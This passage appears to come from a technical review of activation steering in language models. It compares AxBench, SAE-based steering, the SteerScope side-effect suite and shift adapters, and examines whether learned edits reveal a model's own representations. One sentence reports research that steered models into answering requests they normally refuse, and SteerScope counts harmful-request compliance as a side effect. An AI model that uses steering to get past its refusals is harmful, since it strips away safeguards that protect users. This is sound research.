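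The rerun used different instructions and replaced GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. It also averaged the scores in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three scores and then averages the results, whereas the rerun averaged each score over a concept's answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer scores 2, 0 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives both answers 0, for an average of 0. The rerun's method gives averages of 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it, so the apparent win over ReFT-r1 at layer 31 isn't reliable.

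Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replace the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users gave their posts on 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. For each feature, they compute the share of a post's tokens on which it is active, and predict the tag if this share is above a threshold. A feature matches a tag well if its share is above the threshold for most posts with the tag and few posts without it. They drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then keep the 50 best matches.

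They tested these features at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. With tags from several of the sites, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench (0.602 and 0.580 on this model). As a control, they steered with 100 random features under their original labels and got results about as poor as AxBench's, so a more lenient test probably doesn't explain the improvement. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement seems to come from matching features to tags.

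Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and stayed ahead on the overall score, though the gap on the concept score nearly closed. The comparison with LoRA is less certain because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used more awkward concepts. LoRA might also have done better if they had trained it on topics such as baseball.

Both papers also changed the set of concepts tested. Arad and colleagues dropped concepts whose features had low output scores, and Jørgensen and Hansen kept only tags that the SAE already represented well. The original test used all 500 concepts for every method. Good selection makes SAEs useful for finding concepts a model can be steered towards, but it doesn't help a developer who needs a particular concept that has no good feature.

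Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some answers that clearly matched the topic. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than GPT-4o-mini did. The trial gave no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another, but it was too small to rule this out.

### Counting the side effects

A steered model can score well on AxBench even if steering has damaged its knowledge or made it less safe. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, a suite that measures such damage. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma 2 models. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the training answers and steering prompts, so GPT-4o-mini no longer judged methods trained on its own text.

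The suite scores how strongly an answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. It separately measures 11 side effects, covering relevance to the instruction, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, maths, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Each side effect is the loss compared with the unsteered model, as a fraction of that measure's range. A composite score averages all 11, so 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the range.

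PSR, which learns to imitate the effect of a written prompt, had the best overall results of the activation edits. It adds a learned direction, and a gate sets the strength for each token based on that token's activation. A-PSR, which edits every layer, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

Yang and colleagues found no activation edit, at any strength they tried, that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects. To check whether this depended on weighting the 11 measures equally, they drew a million random sets of weights. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of draws on both models. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figure was 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model.

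A-PSR can express a concept more strongly than prompting did, so prompting isn't the best choice for every purpose. Prompting also trades relevance for concept expression, and the wording of the prompt gives rough control over how strongly the concept is expressed. On text concepts with the 9B model, a tailored prompt raised concept expression by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04. An instruction to include the concept even if it made no sense raised expression by 1.45 but lowered relevance by 0.51.

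The composite score can hide a large loss on a single measure, and the ranking of the methods changed from one measure to another, especially for refusal of harmless requests. Some weak edits improved performance. On the 2B model, a small push towards certain concepts raised the MMLU score, but a push in the opposite direction removed the gain or lowered the score. The improvement therefore depended on the direction of the push and was not simply an effect of disturbing the model slightly.

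### Training data, layers and languages

The ranking of the methods also depends on the number of training examples. The next table shows the increase in SteerScope's version of the AxBench score over the unsteered model, with 144 and 24 training examples per concept.

| Method | 2B, 144 | 2B, 24 | 9B, 144 | 9B, 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.91 |
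| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| PSR at one layer | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ODESteer | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The two sets of results come from slightly different tests. Prompting needs no training examples, so its changes of 0.06 and 0.03 indicate roughly how much the tests differ. Most of the trained methods drop by far more.

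With 144 examples, A-PSR beat prompting on both models, and LoReFT was slightly ahead of it on the smaller one. With 24 examples, prompting led on both. Among the trained methods, HyperSteer lost the least on the 9B model. It uses a network trained on many concepts to produce a steering vector from a written description, so it has less to learn about each new concept.

Scores also depended on which 24 examples a method received. For both A-PSR and LoReFT on the 2B model, the score for a given concept had a standard deviation of about 0.12 across five sets of examples.

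Some of the drop could come from the choice of strength. Yang and colleagues chose one strength for each method using the full data and kept it for the smaller training sets. AxBench chooses a strength for every concept, which helps methods whose best strength varies.

PSR gives the clearest evidence on how the number of edited layers affects scores, because the table includes both a single-layer and an all-layer version. Editing every layer instead of one nearly tripled its score on the 2B model and raised it by about a quarter on the 9B model. The single-layer version edits layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% of the way through the 9B model. Some of the single-layer methods' improvement on the 9B model may therefore come from editing at a better relative depth.

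LoReFT and LoRA edited four layers in these tests, while RePS, ReFT-r1 and difference in means edited one. The table therefore compares complete set-ups, and a higher score doesn't show that one formula is better than another.

ODESteer barely worked here, although it had matched CAA on TruthfulQA. Spherical Steering also scored close to zero. Both methods may be better at shifting a model between answers it might already give than at introducing an unrelated topic. If so, the results depend on the task as much as on any of the settings.

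Yang and colleagues also gave the steered models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The next table gives the share of the English gain that remained.

| Method | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 100% | 95% |
| A-PSR | 92% | 96% |
| LoRA | 92% | 94% |
| LoReFT | 79% | 80% |
| RePS | 57% | 76% |
| Difference in means | 46% | 88% |

The concept usually carried over to other languages, but the answers became less relevant to the question. With RePS on the 2B model, concept expression rose by 0.92 in English and 0.89 in the other languages, while relevance fell by 0.48 and 0.82, respectively.

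### A constant vector at every layer

In November 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić tested a very simple edit that also applies to every layer, which they call a shift adapter, in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. It trains one constant vector for each layer and adds it to the activation of every token, like the constant vectors that Adila and colleagues compared with LoRA and ReFT.

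Gröger and colleagues trained it on 17 tasks with 18 models, from half a billion to 27 billion parameters. The tasks included text classification, commonsense reasoning and science questions. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 62.0% |
| Shift adapter | 74.6% |
| LoRA, rank eight | 74.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 71.8% |

The shift adapter was within 1.2 points of LoRA on every task and within 1.1 on every model. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, it had about 40,000 trainable parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

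Adila and colleagues had found constant vectors 0.4 to 4.2 points behind LoRA. Their results may differ from these because their tasks included arithmetic and nested operations on lists. The 17 tasks here seem to need very little capacity, since LoRA's accuracy changed by only 0.3 points between rank one and rank 64. They are therefore unlikely to reveal what a constant vector lacks. Full fine-tuning also did worse than LoRA, perhaps because it overfitted or the training settings didn't suit it.

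The gap was much larger in the comparison with other steering vectors. Gröger and colleagues computed three vectors without training: a difference in means, the main direction in which the paired differences vary, and a vector taken from a prompt with worked examples. They chose each vector's strength on 200 instructions and tested it on 800 others. The scores measure how closely the answers matched the target behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match.

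| Behaviours | Shift adapter | Best untrained vector |
|---|---|---|
| Four traits, such as a language or persona | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Three transformations, such as returning the last word | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Two arbitrary rules, a cipher and a lookup table | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| All nine | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Both kinds of edit act at the same place in the model, so this is good evidence for training the vector. It agrees with the earlier experiments on LoFiT, where training the offsets mattered far more than choosing the heads. But these scores measure only the target behaviour, so a method could score well while damaging other abilities.

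Gröger and colleagues also varied the strength of their trained vectors. The vectors kept at least 90% of their effect at 0.80 to 1.34 times their trained length, and half of it at 0.61 to 1.86 times. A coarse search for the strength of an untrained vector could miss the useful range.

On AxBench with Gemma 2 2B, the shift adapter scored 0.87 and CAA scored 0.21. The shift adapter also scored higher than prompting, which got 0.70 and 0.73 on this model in the original benchmark, though prompting was weakest on the 2B model.

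### Where prompting now stands

In early 2025, prompting had the highest average score on AxBench by a wide margin. The best trained edits have since overtaken it on Gemma 2, given enough examples. Prompting is still the better default when examples are scarce or side effects matter, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

How prompting and steering compare in much larger models is less certain. AxBench, the two papers on SAEs and SteerScope all use Gemma 2 models with at most nine billion parameters, which are now old and small. In tests of RePS on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, prompting still clearly outperformed a single trained vector.

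These benchmarks also suit prompting, because a sentence is enough to describe each target. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers trained these models to follow such instructions. The ranking could change for a behaviour that the model resists. For example, when Hsu and colleagues steered models to answer requests they would normally refuse, the choice of method mattered far more than it did for most other behaviours.

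AxBench doesn't include LoFiT or SEA, and neither is among SteerScope's 23 methods or in the longer catalogue of steering methods by Yang and colleagues. Gröger and colleagues mention LoFiT as related work but leave it out of their main comparisons. The tested method most similar to LoFiT is the shift adapter. Both add trained constants, but LoFiT adds them to selected attention heads instead of the residual stream. None of the tested methods uses SEA's pair of projections, so the comparison by Wang and colleagues remains the best guide to how SEA ranks.

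## What a learned edit shows about the model

Benchmarks score the text a steered model writes, so they don't show whether a successful edit has found the model's own representation of a behaviour or some other way to produce the same text. The difference matters to anyone who cites an edit as evidence that, for example, a model has an honesty direction that developers could monitor.

### Reasons to think an edit uses what is already there

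A probe can show only that an activation contains some information. An edit changes the activation, so it also tests whether later layers respond. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering is a causal intervention because it targets a particular variable, changes it in a controlled way and has predictable effects downstream.

In *ReFT*, Wu, Arora and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from an experiment in which a rank-four edit at four layers taught a base model to follow instructions. Each direction in the edit combines thousands of neurons, the individual entries of the activation. They call this a serious challenge to research that interprets neurons one at a time, and suggest assuming from the start that a neuron plays different roles in different contexts. The experiment shows that a small subspace can control a broad behaviour, but not that the unedited model uses that subspace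 for the same purpose.

A direction that both detects and steers a concept is better evidence that the model uses that direction than one that does only one of these. ReFT-r1 learned such directions on AxBench. Detection shows that the direction represents the concept in ordinary text, and steering shows that later layers respond to it. This still doesn't prove that the model uses the direction, because one part of the vector could account for detection and another for steering.

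### New causal paths

Wu, Arora and colleagues concede that ReFT may work by creating new causal paths or by changing the strength of existing ones, and they leave the question to later research.

LoReFT can easily create a new path, because W reads from one set of directions and R writes to another. In the earlier example, the edit set the first entry of the activation to 3 plus half the second entry. The second entry may not have influenced the first in the original model. Training the edit adds this connection, so the edit's success is not evidence that the original model had it.

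Some results suggest that a learned edit can work without using a direction the model already had. A constant rank-one edit could make LLaMA-7B recite a random sequence of up to 128 tokens, and the model can hardly have had a direction for that sequence before training. When Hsu and colleagues trained the strength of an edit to depend on the activation, random directions worked about as well as directions from a probe on six of 11 behaviours.

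Success with a more flexible edit is weaker evidence about the model. Ostermann and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that some claims about what a network represents become vacuous if the map between network and concept can be nonlinear, because a sufficiently flexible map can match almost any network to a concept.

### The dispute over subspace swaps

LoReFT builds on distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace where swapping activations between two inputs changes the output as predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a swap can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

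They illustrate this with a network that turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output is always x. The first entry is disconnected because it carries x but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, since it could change the output but is always 0. Only the third entry both carries x and affects the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The table shows what happens when we swap the coordinate along different directions.

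| Direction swapped | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First entry | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second entry | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third entry | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction combines the disconnected entry with the dormant one. The two inputs differ along this direction because of the disconnected entry, and the swap passes that difference to the dormant entry, which changes the output. The direction can be used to both detect and steer x, but in an ordinary run the signal goes through the third entry.

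The same network shows why something can work for detection but not for steering, or the reverse. The first entry detects x perfectly but can't steer, while the second can steer but detects nothing. Both failures occur in language models. Differences in means had the best detection score on AxBench but steered poorly. Tan and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which vectors that changed a behaviour sometimes classified it poorly.

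Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go shopping and John then hands something to someone the model must name. The correct name is "Mary", which appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

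DAS nevertheless found a direction inside that MLP that partly controlled the answer. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 independent input directions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues repeated the swap after removing the part of the DAS direction that has no effect. In the residual stream, they similarly removed the part that has no effect on the queries of three of the later heads.

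The next table shows the percentage of the correct name's log-odds lead over the wrong name that each swap removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What they swapped | Lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
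| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot affect the output in an ordinary run eliminated most of the direction's effect, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name. The residual-stream direction passed both tests.

These results came from sentences with new names, objects and templates, so the MLP direction was not simply overfitted to its training examples. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect to find such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

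Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had worked on DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations usually vary along some directions that the next matrix maps to zero, so even a direction that faithfully follows the signal will usually have a component that is mapped to zero.

The paper's main example is the third entry of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is its projection onto these weights, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction seems to fail the test too.

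The example depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Wu, Geiger and colleagues expect rescaling it to length one to make the failure worse, but the swap then gives an output of 5 and the direction passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because after rescaling both tests use the same vector. The test therefore can't identify the bad direction in this network at either length. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the network's hidden layer would exchange the roles of the two directions. They rely on the boundaries between real components, such as MLPs and attention heads, to make the distinction meaningful.

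The reply also questions the evidence from GPT-2. Wu, Geiger and colleagues view a swap that flips 4% of answers as a failure to find anything. They show that the other measure, the share of the correct answer's lead that a swap removes, can mislead. A swap that lowers the correct answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the lead but changes no answers. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their original paper. They note that several components often share one job, so a single component is important if swapping it reliably removes half the lead.

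A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, is easier to criticise. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that such a direction can pass the test just by reproducing the answer it was trained to produce.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues reran DAS, swaps in the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers, and swaps in the MLP flipped 4%. The groups disagree mainly about what counts as an explanation. The evidence favours the cautious reading that a successful swap inside an MLP doesn't show that the MLP normally determines the answer.

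LoReFT is less exposed to this problem because it edits the residual stream, which everything computed earlier for that token must pass through. But its new coordinates are learned rather than taken from a real source input, so training can set them to any values that produce the right answer, including values along directions that are normally dormant.

### Different vectors with the same effect

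Even an edit that uses an existing path may not identify a unique direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the usual approximation for a small edit. If o is the list of scores for the next token, then

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the scores' responses to small changes in h. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv. The set of all such n is the null space of J, and adding any of them to v gives a different vector with the same first-order effect.

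For example, suppose there are three entries and two scores, and J has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The vector n = (1, 1, −1) is in the null space of J. Subtracting n once or twice from v = (1, 0, 0) gives the other rows of this table.

| Vector added | Change in the scores | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, −1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (−1, −2, 2) | (1, 0) | −0.33 |

No one could tell from the scores alone which vector was added, even though the second is orthogonal to v and the third points partly in the opposite direction.

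The algebra is correct, but it is less certain to apply to real models. In this example, the null space exists because there are more entries than scores. A language model has perhaps 50,000 scores and 4,096 entries, so J may have no exact null space. J also changes with the prompt, so n would have to be in its null space for every prompt. The approximation gets worse as α grows.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts, and find only 57 to 139 active directions. But 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 directions of variation. Also, a direction can have a large effect even if activations don't vary along it, like the dormant entry in the small network.

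Direct tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector to v barely changed a classifier's score for traits such as formality, but the next-token scores changed a great deal when the perpendicular vector was as long as v. For formality on Qwen, v moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9, whereas a vector in the null space would not have moved them at all.

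The paper emphasises that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the scores further, by 57.8. But the replacement also removes v's effect. Two unrelated changes of 43.7 and 40.9 would combine to about 60, close to the observed 57.8, so the perpendicular vector seems to have no special property.

The argument is stronger for a coarse measure of behaviour, which many different outputs can satisfy. For example, some of the vectors that Tan and colleagues built from labelled answers worked about as well as the actual difference in means, despite being nearly orthogonal to it.

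### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering may also put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. In the small network, natural activations always have the form (x, 0, x), but the swap produced (3, 2, 1). Later layers' responses to such a state may reveal little about how they process ordinary text.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost always moves activations outside the set that prompts can produce. The result applies when the steering vector is a difference in means computed from at least two examples of each kind. For any two different prompts and any token position in each, the steered activation from the first prompt has zero probability of equaling the natural activation from the second.

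The probability is over the model's random starting weights, which must come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian. The proof also assumes that the MLPs use smooth functions that equal their Taylor series, such as GELU, and that the numbers have unlimited precision. Mishra and colleagues extend the result to trained models using earlier work on training with a finite number of gradient descent steps.

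The distance between the two activations is then a smooth function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so finding one choice of weights with a nonzero distance is enough to show that the distance is almost never zero. Even if someone chooses v to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

This result is weaker than it may sound. Prompts of a given length can produce only finitely many activations, while activation space is continuous, so nearly every point lies outside the set they produce. Even a shift of a billionth would usually move an activation out of that set, without noticeably affecting the model. Interpretation depends on how far steering moves the activation from natural ones, which the theorem doesn't establish.

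Mishra and colleagues tested three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in turn. The algorithm recovered the prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token for all the steered activations. When they kept the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and it produced the unsteered behaviour. Steering therefore moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them close to those of another. But the search covered only prompts of the same length, so a longer prompt could still produce activations close to the steered ones.

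### Tests that could separate the explanations

Transfer to new inputs rules out simple memorisation. When Tan and colleagues fitted a vector to a single question on one Qwen model, the steered model answered 65 of 100 new questions with that first question's answer letter. A vector fitted to 40 questions instead raised accuracy on new questions to at least 93%. But the MLP direction in GPT-2 also transferred to new names and templates, so an edit can transfer without using the model's normal path.

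Agreement between independently trained edits is more informative if the training methods differ, because repeating one method can reproduce that method's biases. LoFiT selected roughly the same heads with different random seeds, which shows that its procedure is stable. Tan and colleagues fitted vectors to two separate sets of 40 questions. These vectors also agreed fairly well, with cosines of 0.71 to 0.92, but they were nearly orthogonal to the honest direction.

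Two vectors can also have a low cosine similarity but the same effect, if they differ only in parts that later layers don't use. Comparing Jv for each vector over many prompts would avoid this problem. Cheng and colleagues made a related comparison and found that three quite different vectors acted through largely the same connections.

The most direct test is to follow the edit's effect through the model. Makelov and colleagues did this for the residual-stream direction in GPT-2. They found that the heads earlier work had identified as the source of the signal write to this direction. The direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions.

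Wu, Geiger and colleagues traced where the signal enters. In the decisive layer, swaps flipped 11% of answers at the input, 48% at the attention output and 69% at the end of the layer. No single attention head in that layer was enough, so the signal seems to depend on several heads together.

A similar test for LoReFT would compare the coordinates the edit sets, Wh + b, with the coordinates Rh that the unedited model reaches when prompted for the same behaviour. If they are close and the same later heads respond, the edit probably uses a path the model already has. If no such prompt brings the activation near those coordinates, training has more likely built a new path or activated a dormant one.
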